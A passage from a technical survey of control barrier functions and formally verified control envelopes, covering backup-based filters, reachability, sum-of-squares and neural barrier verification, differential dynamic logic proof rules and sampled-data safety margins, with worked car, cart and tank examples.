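They also simulated AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale autonomous car, with random disturbances. The crash rate was 0.80 for a planner without a barrier, 0.15 for a shielded planner with a high-order barrier that ignored the actuator limits, and 0.12 with the policy barrier. A version that also simulated sampled disturbances had a rate of 0.09. In these simulations, having a barrier mattered much more than which barrier was used.

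Backup methods can be too strict even when the backup manoeuvre is good. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of them and finds a shared limitation: they count a state as safe only if the backup manoeuvre would succeed from there. Suppose a car is about to steer around an obstacle and its backup is to brake in a straight line. The filter intervenes once braking would no longer stop the car in time, even if the planned steering is safe. If the obstacles are moving, the filter also has to compare each point of the backup trajectory with where the obstacles will be at that moment, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out.

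When there are several requirements, one manoeuvre has to meet them all. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) gives a definition under which h is a list of functions and, in every state, a single admissible input must satisfy the barrier condition of each. This condition rules out conflicts in which one barrier requires a car to brake harder than another permits.

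### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* calculates, for each state, the highest minimum future value of ρ that any admissible controller could achieve, without fixing the manoeuvre in advance. The states where this value is non-negative form the largest control invariant set in which the requirement holds. For the car, full braking is the best manoeuvre, so the computation reproduces d − v²/(2B) as a table of numbers.

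A grid-based reachability solver takes the model, the requirement and the actuator limits as inputs. It divides the state space into a grid and works backwards in time, updating each point from its neighbours until the values settle. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points and a system with four variables needs 100 million. The F-16 model, with 16 variables, would need 10³². Knoedler and colleagues say grid solvers are limited to systems with fewer than five state variables. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* uses a four-variable reachability computation as the reference for the safe sets of its three methods.

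Stopping the computation early can also invalidate the result. The usual procedure starts with all states that meet the requirement and removes those from which a violation is unavoidable. Until it finishes, the remaining set may still contain such states. He et al. instead start from a valid barrier with a small safe set, obtained by linearising the system, and add states from which the controller can reach that set within a given number of steps. Every intermediate result is then valid, and the safe set never shrinks. The exact functions are still too hard to calculate in general, so He et al. approximate them with learned ones.

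### Searching among polynomials

*Sum-of-squares* methods look for h among polynomials of a chosen degree. They use the fact that a polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which a computer can test efficiently. Ames and colleagues give the conditions for a polynomial model, a polynomial requirement ρ and a polynomial controller β that respects the actuator limits. There must be positive constants a and c, and sums of squares s₁ and s₂, such that both of these are sums of squares:

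−h − c + s₁ρ
L_f h + L_g h β + ah − s₂h

If the first expression is non-negative, h is negative wherever ρ is negative, so every state in the safe set meets the requirement. If the second is non-negative, the controller β achieves h' ≥ −ah wherever h ≥ 0.

The car passes this test with a small gap c in front of the wall. With ρ = d, β = −B, h = d − c − v²/(2B) and s₁ = 1, the first expression reduces to v²/(2B), which is a square. Full braking gives h' = 0, so the second expression is zero with s₂ = a.

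The search is harder than this check because the unknown h multiplies the unknowns a and s₂, which puts the problem outside the class that solvers handle efficiently. Programs therefore alternate between improving h with a and s₂ fixed and adjusting a and s₂ with h fixed. Ames and colleagues report that researchers obtained barriers for lane keeping and cruise control this way. The resulting barrier may be needlessly cautious, and the problem grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 4,845 in sixteen. Systems whose equations contain sines or other non-polynomial terms also need an approximation or a change of variables first.

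### Learning a barrier from data

A neural network can represent an h that has no convenient formula. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) assumes a known model and recordings of an expert operating the system safely. Training requires h to be clearly positive at recorded states and clearly negative at sampled points in a layer around the recorded region. It also requires the expert's command at each recorded state to satisfy the barrier condition, so the recordings serve the same purpose as a backup manoeuvre.

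These conditions apply only at individual points. Robey and colleagues extend them to the space in between by bounding how fast h can change. Suppose that h is at most −0.1 at each sampled point of the layer and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then h is negative throughout the layer if every state in it is less than 0.05 from a sample. Covering a unit square this densely takes somewhat more than 100 points, and covering a six-dimensional cube takes more than a million. The learned safe set also has to be smaller than the region the expert visited, because h can fall from positive to negative only over some distance.

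Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions of their theorem on a problem with two state variables. They also applied the method to collision avoidance between two drones, in one case using demonstrations by people playing a video game.

Other methods train without an expert and penalise the network wherever it violates the barrier condition. Knoedler and colleagues warn that this can produce a very small or empty safe set, since a function with few safe states has few conditions to meet. They describe earlier work that avoids this by training the network to predict the result of a backup policy. Either way, training only makes violations rarer, so somebody still has to verify the network before relying on it.

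He and colleagues allow for the remaining error by requiring a command that takes the next state inside the safe set by at least a fixed margin, whereas an ordinary discrete-time barrier requires only that the state stay inside. A sufficiently accurate approximation is then still valid. In continuous time, the filter needs only the network's gradient at the present state, and its optimisation problem remains a quadratic program. In discrete time, the filter has to evaluate the network at the next state, which depends on the command in a complicated way, so the problem is harder to solve. They therefore train a function of state and command that is quadratic in the command, which makes the problem easy to solve again. They tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum between elastic walls.

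Larger systems are still difficult. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) combines approximation with verification under actuator limits and leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests whether language models can propose certificates directly. For systems with inputs, the model receives the equations, the starting set and the unsafe set, and must return a barrier certificate and a controller that work together.

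### Writing an envelope by hand

An engineer who writes a dL model faces the same search in a different notation. For the car, the engineer first chooses braking as the fallback and derives the invariant v² ≤ 2Bd. Any other action then needs a *guard*, a condition under which the invariant still holds after the longest possible control cycle. If the car accelerates at A for ε seconds, the guard is the stopping condition from the earlier example:

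d ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2B)

With B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 seconds, a car at 10 m/s may accelerate only if it is at least 17.35 metres from the wall.

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) observes that engineers are good at listing a system's possible actions but find it much harder to identify the exact conditions for using them. Most first designs are wrong, and the engineer has to correct them before a proof succeeds. The resulting guarantee covers every state and every parameter value that the assumptions allow, but obtaining it requires the engineer to invent the invariant and guide the prover.

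### Synthesising an envelope

CESAR automates much of this work. The engineer supplies a *sketch*, a model that contains the assumptions, the available actions, the differential equations and the safety condition, with blanks for the invariant and the guards. CESAR fills the blanks with formulas that should allow the controller as much freedom as possible.

Kabra and colleagues describe the ideal invariant as a game. One player chooses an action at each control cycle and tries to keep the system safe, while the opponent decides how long each cycle lasts, up to ε. The best invariant consists of all states from which the first player can win forever. This description is exact but useless at runtime, because the game has no fixed number of rounds. CESAR therefore restricts the first player to a single action. In their example, a train must stop before a point e on the track, and the chosen action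 is braking. Braking for one cycle and then braking again is the same as braking throughout, so one uninterrupted motion can replace the whole series of rounds. Solving its equation gives

e − p > v²/(2B)

where p is the train's position. This is the braking barrier once more, and CESAR obtained it by the same reasoning as the policy construction, with algebra in place of simulation. It then calculates the guard for acceleration, which is the formula above with a strict inequality, and finds that braking needs no guard.

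A solution must also ensure that in every state of the invariant, at least one guard is true. An ordinary dL safety proof does not guarantee this. The condition rules out models like that of the tank in the rain.

Some systems have no single action that is safe forever. In one benchmark, a robot moves through an L-shaped corridor at a constant speed V and can only go left or down. In the vertical arm, it can go down indefinitely. In the horizontal arm, it must go left until it is above the vertical arm and then turn. CESAR finds the safe states in the horizontal arm by allowing the fallback to switch actions once, and allowing a second switch adds no more. It also finds that Vε must be less than the width of the corridor, since otherwise the robot might pass the opening between two decisions.

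The table shows the results on all eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Synthesis (s) | Check by KeYmaera X (s) | Optimal | Fallback must switch | Equations solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 14 | 9 | yes | no | yes |
| Sled | 20 | 8 | yes | no | yes |
| Intersection | 49 | 44 | yes | no | yes |
| Parachute | 46 | 8 | not shown | no | no |
| Curvebot | 26 | 9 | not shown | no | no |
| Coolant | 49 | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
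| Corridor | 20 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Power station | 26 | 17 | yes | yes | yes |

KeYmaera X proved all eight solutions correct. A solution is "optimal" if no larger invariant or more permissive guard exists, and Kabra and colleagues tested this by hand. The program could not solve the equations for the parachute and the Curvebot, so it used properties that the motion preserves, and the resulting envelope may be stricter than necessary.

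The limiting factor is the computation time for quantifier elimination, which brings even small models close to what is feasible. The train and corridor models each have only two continuously changing quantities besides the clock. CESAR finished one benchmark in 26 seconds when it simplified its formulas at intermediate stages, but did not finish within 20 minutes without that simplification.

In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to models in which the environment also makes choices, such as a car ahead that may brake suddenly. Their program solved five new problems that CESAR could not express, in 21 to 233 seconds. One involved a surgical robot whose controller can choose any non-negative damping factor. Another involved a vehicle that must keep changing direction forever, which no fallback with a limited number of switches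 can do.

On the older benchmarks, the new program was about as fast as CESAR. The timings are only a rough guide, since CESAR took 312 seconds on the coolant problem in this comparison but 49 in the earlier paper, on the same type of laptop. In 25 further problems, a quadcopter had to reach a target area between obstacles. The new program solved 17 and ran out of time on the others. NYCS, a more specialised tool that works with fixed numbers instead of symbolic parameters, solved all 25. Kabra and colleagues say that they chose examples with interesting control decisions rather than complicated dynamics to avoid the algebraic bottleneck.

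### Shared difficulties and separate ones

The main difficulty for both methods is finding the states from which the system can recover, and a good fallback helps most with this. Results from one method can also be used in the other. A polynomial h from a sum-of-squares search can serve as a candidate loop invariant in dL, and subtracting one side of CESAR's train invariant from the other gives a barrier function.

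Invariants from dL proofs and barrier functions cannot always be converted into each other. The corridor's invariant is two regions joined by "or", which form an L shape. dL handles this easily, but a barrier function needs a gradient, which is a problem at the L's sharp corners. Conversely, a barrier function defined by simulating an F-16 has no formula that a theorem prover can use.

Only the filter requires a choice of α. With the braking barrier, α affects only how early the car slows down, but in the high-order construction it also determines the safe set. Even when theory permits any value, the choice can affect safety in practice. Knoedler and colleagues flew a small quadcopter past an obstacle using a simplified model. With the plain policy barrier, the quadcopter collided at α = 5 but not at sufficiently small values. The version of the barrier that simulated disturbances was safe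 at every value they tried.

A dL envelope has no such setting and permits an action up to the last cycle in which it is safe. At 17.35 metres from the wall, it still lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s², while the filter with α = 1 already requires braking at about 1.3 m/s².

Proof labour and symbolic arithmetic are mainly burdens of dL, and they limit it to smaller models than simulation can handle, but its results are more general. CESAR's train formulas hold for every positive A, B and ε and for a track of any length. A grid computation covers a bounded region and one set of parameter values, and needs another dimension for each parameter that may vary. If the brakes wear, an engineer can substitute a new value of B into the formula but would have to repeat the grid computation.

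## Checking that a candidate is valid

Designers obtain candidates for h from simulated fallbacks, polynomial searches or trained networks, and most of these methods leave open whether the candidate is valid. A filter depends on the answer, because its quadratic program has no solution at a state where no admissible command satisfies the barrier condition. The question is whether this statement is true:

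for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0, there is an admissible u such that
L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))

The function h must also be negative at every state that violates the original requirement, since otherwise the filter would keep the system in a set that contains unsafe states. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) write both conditions as one formula over the whole state region.

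### Removing the choice of input

For the most common actuator limits, the "there is" statement can be checked without searching for a command at each of infinitely many states. These limits give every actuator its own fixed range, so the admissible commands form a box. Because the left-hand side is linear in u, it is largest when each actuator is at one end of its range: the upper end if its entry in L_g h is positive, and the lower end if it is negative. An actuator with the range −U to U then contributes U times the absolute value of its entry, and the condition depends only on the state.

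Consider a cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂ whose motor sets the acceleration u, between −U and U:

x₁' = x₂
x₂' = u

The candidate h = 1 − x₁² − x₁x₂ − x₂² describes a tilted ellipse of safe states. Its rate of change is

h' = −2x₁x₂ − x₂² − (x₁ + 2x₂)u

With the best command, the last term becomes U|x₁ + 2x₂|, so h is valid if

−2x₁x₂ − x₂² + U|x₁ + 2x₂| ≥ −α(h)

at every state in the ellipse. On the edge the right-hand side is zero, and no choice of α can help. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.577, which lies on the edge, the left-hand side is −1 + 1.73U. A motor with U = 0.5 is therefore too weak, and the candidate is invalid. Working through the whole edge shows that U must be at least about 0.605. With α = 1, the interior adds no further restriction.

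### Why sampled states are not a proof

If the motor's limit is U = 0.6, just below the threshold, the condition fails on two short stretches of the edge and in a thin sliver beside each. One stretch lies around (0.40, 0.74), where the best achievable h' is about −0.01. With α = 1, the failing states make up roughly 1/5,000 of the safe set. A test at 1,000 random states would miss all of them about four times out of five, and the designer would then install a filter that has no admissible command in some safe states.

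Samples can prove a candidate valid if the checker also bounds how fast the condition can change between them, as in the method of Robey and colleagues. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) applies this idea to discrete-time systems with random disturbances. Its procedure trains a small neural network on a finite set of states, searches for counterexamples on a grid fine enough for the known rate of change, adds any it finds to the training set, and repeats. The networks had hidden layers of four or eight neurons, and the experiments stopped after at most ten rounds.

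This approach works only if the condition holds by some margin at every sample. The braking barrier for the car and the wall has no margin at its edge, where the condition requires h' ≥ 0 and full braking achieves exactly 0. A bound on the rate of change therefore cannot rule out a small violation between samples, however dense they are. A designer has to either give up part of the safe set to create a margin or use a method that can handle equality.

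### Certificates made of squares

Algebra can handle equality. If the cart's motor has no limit, the condition on the edge can fail only where x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, because anywhere else a large enough command makes h' positive. The following identity shows that it doesn't fail there either:

L_f h − 2x₂ L_g h = 3x₂²

Where L_g h is zero, L_f h equals 3x₂², which is never negative. Multiplying out confirms the identity for every state at once. Physically, it means that the command u = −2x₂ gives h' = 3x₂².

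Earlier sum-of-squares methods for control barrier functions fix a controller and then verify h for it, so the result depends on which controller is chosen. For example, u = −2x₂ can reach 2.3 within the ellipse, so a check with this controller would reject the candidate for a motor with U = 1, even though the candidate is valid for that motor. Clark (2022), in *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, checks whether a counterexample exists without fixing a controller.

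Clark's method starts by eliminating the command. The admissible commands may form any region bounded by linear inequalities, not only a box. At a given state, these inequalities and the barrier condition are all linear in u. Farkas's lemma, a result from linear algebra, states that such a system has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of its inequalities gives a contradiction. For the cart, a counterexample on the edge consists of a state and two non-negative multipliers y₁ and y₂ with

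y₁ − y₂ = L_g h
U(y₁ + y₂) + L_f h < 0

The smallest possible value of y₁ + y₂ is |L_g h|, so this condition is equivalent to the earlier one but avoids the absolute value, which is not a polynomial.

The second step is to prove that these polynomial conditions have no solution. The Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry, guarantees that whenever a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution, an algebraic identity built from sums of squares proves it. Once the designer fixes the degree of the polynomials in the identity, a computer can search for them with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. If the search fails, the candidate may still be valid, because the identity may need polynomials of higher degree.

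The conference version, *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2021), did not cover actuator limits. The longer paper adds them, along with trigonometric terms and safe sets made from unions of several regions, and tests the approach on a linearised quadrotor with limited actuators. Clark also distinguishes between showing that a suitable command exists at each boundary state and showing that a continuous controller can supply those commands, which needs a further argument.

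Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic and stop when the errors are small. Suppose the polynomial that must be a sum of squares is 3x₂² − 10⁻⁹x₁². A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ may report success, yet the polynomial is negative wherever x₂ = 0 and x₁ ≠ 0. *Comparative Analysis* restricts the coefficients of its polynomials to between −100 and 100 for numerical stability, which makes such problems less likely but does not exclude them. If there is enough slack, the designer can round the solver's output to fractions and verify the sum-of-squares identity exactly, so that the proof no longer depends on the solver.

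### Solvers that search for a counterexample

A solver for nonlinear real arithmetic, such as Z3, searches for a state that satisfies the negation of the validity formula. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the candidate is valid. If it finds one, the candidate fails at that state. A finding of validity depends on the solver being correct, and solvers of this kind are large programs that can contain bugs.

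*Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) compares the SMT solver Z3 with sum-of-squares programming on systems that combine differential equations with algebraic constraints. In one example, Z3 took 247 seconds, while a degree-two sum-of-squares program with 870 unknown parameters took 11 seconds. A degree-four program would have had 16,360, but the paper gives no running time for it.

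In another example, a robot arm with a flexible link, the sum-of-squares check of a polynomial took 9.5 seconds, while Z3 checked a neural barrier in 5.4 seconds. The network stored 153 parameters, but only four were independent trained quantities, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks. Vertovec and colleagues describe solvers like Z3 as a bottleneck that limits network size and the number of state variables.

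Language models can also propose certificates for these tools to check. *LLM2Cert* (2026) combines these proposals with arithmetic solvers and the proof assistant Lean. A model's mistakes then waste time but do not make the result unsound, as long as the checker is correct and is given the right conditions.

### Verifying neural barriers by bounding them

Verifiers for larger networks replace the exact condition with simpler bounds. The verifier by Vertovec and colleagues divides the state region into small cells and computes, for each cell, two linear functions that enclose the network's output. It works layer by layer from the input, enclosing each neuron's curved function, such as tanh, between two straight lines.

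The barrier condition also needs the gradient of the network. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and the entries of these matrices vary over the cell. The condition then multiplies the gradient by the system's dynamics, which vary too. To bound a product of two such quantities p and q, Vertovec and colleagues use a McCormick relaxation. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives a lower bound without a product of unknowns:

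pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀

If p lies between 1 and 2 and q between 3 and 5, this bound is too low by at most 1 × 2 = 2. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error to 0.5, so smaller cells give much tighter bounds.

If the lower bound on the condition is non-negative throughout a cell, the verifier accepts the cell. Otherwise it divides the cell and tries again. The cells are simplices, which generalise triangles to higher dimensions, and a linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner. A graphics processor can calculate the bounds for many cells at once.

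Vertovec and colleagues report that the method verifies larger networks than solver-based techniques. It also works with many activation functions, whereas earlier methods that divide the state region in this way required ReLU, which outputs the larger of its input and zero. But the number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The condition must also hold with some margin, because where it holds with equality, even a slightly loose lower bound stays negative however often the verifier divides the cell.

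ReLU networks allow a more exact check because they are linear on each of many separate regions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) enumerates the relevant regions and checks the conditions on each. The enumeration takes most of the computation time, and it takes longer when there are more regions.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes verification part of training. Its loss function measures violations over whole sets of states instead of individual samples, so a network whose training converges is valid by construction. As with other training methods, convergence is not guaranteed. The networks in its architecture comparison had either five to ten neurons per hidden layer or a single linear layer of ten, which was not expressive enough for complex systems.

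### Exact elimination

Quantifier elimination can decide whether a candidate is valid without bounds or tolerances, as long as h, α and the model are polynomial. It can also leave parameters as symbols. With U unspecified in the cart's edge condition, it returns a condition on U alone, equivalent to U ≥ 0.605 to three decimal places. A sampling test or a numerical verifier would need a new run for every motor.

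In the worst case, the running time of exact quantifier elimination grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 for n = 2 but more than four billion for n = 5. Exact elimination is therefore practical mainly for small models, or for larger ones that a proof has first broken into small pieces.

### A proof rule for barrier functions

Differential dynamic logic (dL) can break the problem down this way. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (Panja and Platzer, 2026) treats control barrier functions as a special case of a wider class called *comparison invariants*. Both need α to be locally Lipschitz. A control barrier function also needs α to be strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, whereas a comparison invariant only needs α to be non-decreasing, so α may be zero everywhere.

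The rule for control barrier functions reduces a claim about motion to two claims about arithmetic:

1. α is locally Lipschitz, strictly increasing and zero at zero.
2. At every state in the model's evolution domain, some admissible u satisfies h' + α(h) ≥ 0.

The second premise essentially restates the validity question. If all the functions are polynomial, both premises are statements of real arithmetic, and quantifier elimination can decide them. The rule already covers the step from the inequality holding at each instant to safety over time, so an engineer does not have to prove that step for each system.

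That argument formalises the comparison lemma. The proof introduces a new variable z that follows z' = −α(z) and starts at or below h. A variable like this, which appears in the proof but not in the plant, is called a *differential ghost*. It must not grow to infinity in finite time, because a proof about the combined system would then cover the real motion only up to that time. For example, a ghost that follows z' = z² and starts at 1 reaches infinity after one second. Panja and Platzer rule this out with a bound that follows from the Lipschitz condition.

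The main step resembles the earlier proof for constant α. Let k be the Lipschitz constant of α, and consider e^(kt)(h − z). Its derivative is

e^(kt) (k(h − z) + h' + α(z))

Since h' ≥ −α(h), the bracket is at least k(h − z) − (α(h) − α(z)). While h ≥ z, α(h) − α(z) is at most k(h − z), so the bracket is not negative. So h stays above z, which stays above zero.

For several barriers, a vector version of the rule requires a single admissible u that satisfies all the conditions at once, so the conditions cannot conflict. The underlying comparison needs an extra hypothesis, as a small example in the paper shows. In the example, h₁ and h₂ stay at zero, while z₁' = −z₂ and z₂' = 0. If z starts at (0, −1), then z₁ starts equal to h₁ and z₂ starts below h₂, but z₁ = t, so it immediately exceeds h₁. The extra hypothesis rules out couplings in which lowering one component makes another rise faster.

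### The cruise control example

Panja and Platzer illustrate the scalar rule with a car that follows another on a straight road. The lead car has a constant speed v_L ≥ 0, and the gap D must be at least D_min. The input u is the follower's speed, between 0 and u_max. With h = D − D_min, the rate of change is

h' = v_L − u

They choose a positive constant α. It satisfies the first premise, and the second becomes: there is a u between 0 and u_max such that

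v_L − u + αh ≥ 0

Setting u = 0 completes the proof, since a stationary follower can never shorten the gap. Rearranging the inequality gives the largest permitted speed, which is the smaller of v_L + αh and u_max.

The choice u = 0 works at every state with h ≥ 0, but the premise as printed also covers states with h < 0. If the follower is already one metre too close to a stationary car and α = 1, the inequality requires u ≤ −1, which is impossible because the follower cannot reverse. Quantifier elimination would therefore reject the premise. The wider class of comparison invariants allows a repair. If α(h) is αh for positive h and zero for negative h, then u = 0 satisfies the inequality everywhere. This function is not strictly increasing, so the repaired proof uses the rule for comparison invariants instead of the one for control barrier functions.

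The example is also easier than real cruise control, because a car that sets its speed directly can stop at once. But the comparison rule can also handle a car that has to brake. For h = d − v²/(2B), full braking gives h' = 0 at every state with v ≥ 0. With α = 0, both premises hold for every positive B. They hold without slack, which makes a numerical verifier fail, but the comparison rule does not require slack.

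### One input for the whole run or a new one at each state

The conclusion of the rule is the dL formula

h ≥ 0 → ∃u [x' = f(x, u) & Q] h ≥ 0

where Q is the evolution domain. The quantifier ∃u stands before the box, and u has no differential equation of its own. In dL, such a variable stays constant while the plant moves. The formula therefore states that from each safe starting state, one fixed input keeps the system safe for the whole run. The second premise provides less, because it allows a different u at every state.

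A variant of the tank shows that the difference matters. Let x be the amount by which the level exceeds half full, in litres, with h = 1 − x². Rain enters at a rate r that rises steadily from 0 to 4 litres per second over four seconds, and a pump removes u litres per second:

x' = r − u
r' = 1

A controller that always sets u = r holds the level constant, so the barrier condition is satisfiable at every safe state. But if the tank starts half full with r = 0, no constant pump rate keeps the level within its limits. After two seconds x is 2 − 2u, so u must be between 0.5 and 1.5. After four seconds x is 8 − 4u, so u must be between 1.75 and 2.25. If the pump's range is −1 to 5 and the evolution domain limits x to between −2 and 2, both premises of the rule are true for α = 1, including at the unsafe levels, but the conclusion is false.

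The gap arises in the first step of the proof in the paper's appendix. This step replaces u with a *Skolem function*, which supplies a suitable input for each state, and assumes that this function is polynomial and leaves the differential equations locally Lipschitz. The rest of the proof therefore concerns a feedback law that adjusts the input as the state changes. This is a reasonable notion of control invariance, but it differs from the printed formula. The premises also do not guarantee that a polynomial feedback law exists.

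The second premise is still worth proving because it establishes that h satisfies the definition of a control barrier function. The safety theorem of Ames and colleagues then applies to any Lipschitz continuous controller that meets the condition, which is the kind of feedback needed by a filter that recomputes its command continuously. The rule does not provide a control envelope for a digital controller, which holds each command until its next decision. The printed conclusion is true in the cruise control and braking examples because a single constant input happens to work there.

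An engineer can avoid the difficulty by writing a specific feedback law into the differential equations. This leaves no input to choose, and dL has much stronger results for such systems. Panja and Platzer cite work by Platzer and Tan showing that dL is complete for invariants built from polynomial equations and inequalities, which means that if such a set is invariant under polynomial differential equations, a proof exists in dL. Later work extended this result to Noetherian functions, a wider class that includes exponentials and sines. Panja and Platzer leave completeness for control invariance, where the input is still open, to future work.

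They also leave implementing the rules in KeYmaera X to future work. They expect to add them as proof procedures on top of the prover's existing core, which guarantees soundness and would not have to grow. Ishii, writing in October 2026, still used the July 2025 release and its older procedures, including one for barrier arguments about a fixed motion.

An implementation in a prover would test correctness as well as convenience. The paper's first example has h' = −(h − h³), but the text requires h' ≥ h − h³. This fails at h = 0.5, where the left side is −0.375 and the right side is 0.375. A prover would not have accepted the example, though reversing a sign repairs it.

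### Proving a numerically computed envelope

In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) use a fast numerical program to compute a control envelope and then prove in dL that the envelope is correct. The program does not have to be verified, and its rounding errors cannot lead to a false proof.

The numerical part represents sets as *zonotopes*. A zonotope has a centre c and a matrix G whose columns, the generators, are directions. It contains all points c + Gλ where each entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. One generator gives a line segment, two give a parallelogram, and more give shapes with more sides. Zonotopes are useful for reachability analysis because computers can shift, stretch and add them with little computation.

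The envelope is a set of permitted pairs of state and command. Each command must be within the actuator limits, and the controller holds it for one sampling period. Hellwig and colleagues derive a dL rule with two main premises. From every permitted pair, the state must meet the safety requirement throughout the period, and at the end some new command must again form a permitted pair with the state. The rule places the choice of the new command after the motion, so the controller may choose again at every sample, as a digital controller does. The state may leave the invariant set briefly between samples, as long as it meets the safety requirement.

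To prove the premises, the pipeline encloses the motion in a *Taylor model*, a polynomial in time and the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. KeYmaera X can prove that the true motion stays within this enclosure. The pipeline then only has to show that one zonotope lies inside another. General quantifier elimination is too slow for zonotopes with the usual ten to twenty generators, so the pipeline uses a *witness*, a set of numbers that makes containment easy to check.

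In one dimension, a zonotope is an interval. To prove that the interval with centre 0.2 and generator 0.5 lies inside the one with centre 0 and generator 1, the witness gives two factors. The smaller generator is 0.5 times the larger, and the distance between the centres is 0.2 times the larger generator. The factors add up to 0.7, which is at most 1, so the smaller interval fits. In higher dimensions, the factors form a matrix and a vector, and a linear program finds them.

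Exact arithmetic would make this program orders of magnitude slower. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use an ordinary floating-point solver to find approximate factors, then convert them to fractions and tighten the bound of 1 to compensate for the remaining error. KeYmaera X then has to check only a few matrix equations and inequalities.

They tried the pipeline on two systems, each with two state variables and a sampling period of 0.1. The first was a 1 kg mass that had to stay within 1 metre of the origin and below 1 metre per second, with a force of at most 1 newton. The second was a model of a jet engine in which mass flow and pressure rise both had to stay between −0.2 and 0.2. For each system they computed an envelope and a provable Taylor model, but they checked the containment of the zonotopes only by looking at a plot. They note that their containment theorem would allow a formal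 proof.

The printed Taylor models also leave out the disturbances that the numerical program included. For the mass, a disturbance of 0.1 metres per second can shift the position by 0.01 metres in one period, while the proved error bound is about a ten-millionth of a metre. For the jet engine, the proved error bound reaches almost 0.03 after one period, about a seventh of the limit of 0.2. Hellwig and colleagues chose zonotopes because many methods that use them scale polynomially with the number of state variables, but two-variable examples cannot show whether the proofs do too.

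## Sampling, mode switches and running code

The safety theorem for control barrier functions assumes that the barrier condition holds at every moment, so the controller has to update its command continuously. A digital controller measures the state, calculates a command and holds it until the next decision (*zero-order hold*). The state keeps changing during that period, so a command that satisfied the condition at the start may violate it before the period ends. The tank model of Mitsch and Platzer includes the sampling period ε, so its safety proof covers every moment until the next decision.

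### The tank and the car between decisions

For the tank, the barrier rule f ≤ α(m − x) and the proved guard f ≤ (m − x)/ε are the same when α = 1/ε. Suppose m = 1 litre, x = 0.5 litres and ε = 2 seconds. The proved guard permits an inflow of 0.25 litres per second, which just fills the tank in one period. With α = 1 per second, the filter permits 0.5 litres per second, and the level reaches 1.5 litres by the end of the period. A continuously acting filter could use the same α safely, because it would reduce the flow as the level rose.

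Xiao and Li (2025) derive the coefficient 1/ε for general systems from Taylor's theorem in *Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, but they treat the state as constant during the step. This assumption causes no error for the tank, where the rate of change of h depends only on the flow. For a car, the rate also depends on the speed, so α = 1/ε is slightly too large.

For the car approaching a wall, the braking barrier derived earlier is h = d − v²/(2B). The brakes can achieve B = 5 m/s², the acceleration limit is A = 2 m/s², the speed is 10 m/s and the period ε is 0.1 seconds. The car needs 10 metres to stop. With h = 1.2 and α = 1/ε = 10, the filter allows an acceleration of 1 m/s². One period later, the car is 10.195 metres from the wall and needs 10.201 to stop, so h is −0.006. The filter's condition held when the command was computed, but the car can no longer avoid the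 wall.

A larger α makes the error much worse. At h = 0.75 and α = 20, the barrier condition permits up to 2.5 m/s², so the car may accelerate at its maximum of 2 m/s². After one period, h has fallen to −0.664.

The dL guard for full acceleration, given earlier, can be rearranged as

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the current stopping distance, and the second is the amount by which h falls during one period of full acceleration. Here the guard requires 11.414 metres. The car was 11.2 metres from the wall in the first case and 10.75 metres in the second, so the guard would have blocked full acceleration both times. A slower computer increases the required distance, which rises to 14.326 metres with ε = 0.3 seconds.

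### Adding a margin

A filter can keep its quadratic program if the designer adds a margin for what may happen during the hold. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, base their best margin on the second derivative of h. Let η be a number such that h'' never falls below −η during the period, whichever admissible command the controller holds. The filter then enforces

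h' ≥ −αh + εη/2, with α ≤ 1/ε

at each decision. Integrating the bound on h'' twice shows that, t seconds into the period,

h(t) ≥ (1 − αt)h(0) + ηt(ε − t)/2

Both terms are non-negative for every t from 0 to ε, so the state stays in the safe set throughout.

For the car, h'' = −u(1 + u/B). Its lowest value is −2.8, at full acceleration, so η is 2.8 and the margin is 0.14. At h = 1.2 and α = 10, the filter now allows an acceleration of 0.93 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², and h is about 0.008 after one period.

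Older margins are far more cautious. They bound how far the state can move in one period and how quickly the barrier condition can change over that distance. Breeden and colleagues compared several margins on a simulated *unicycle*, a robot that moves in the direction it faces and can turn, with ε = 0.1. The oldest margin raised the required rate of change of h by about 10⁵⁰, which no robot could achieve, while the second-derivative margin raised it by 0.13. Only the controllers with second-derivative margins got through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

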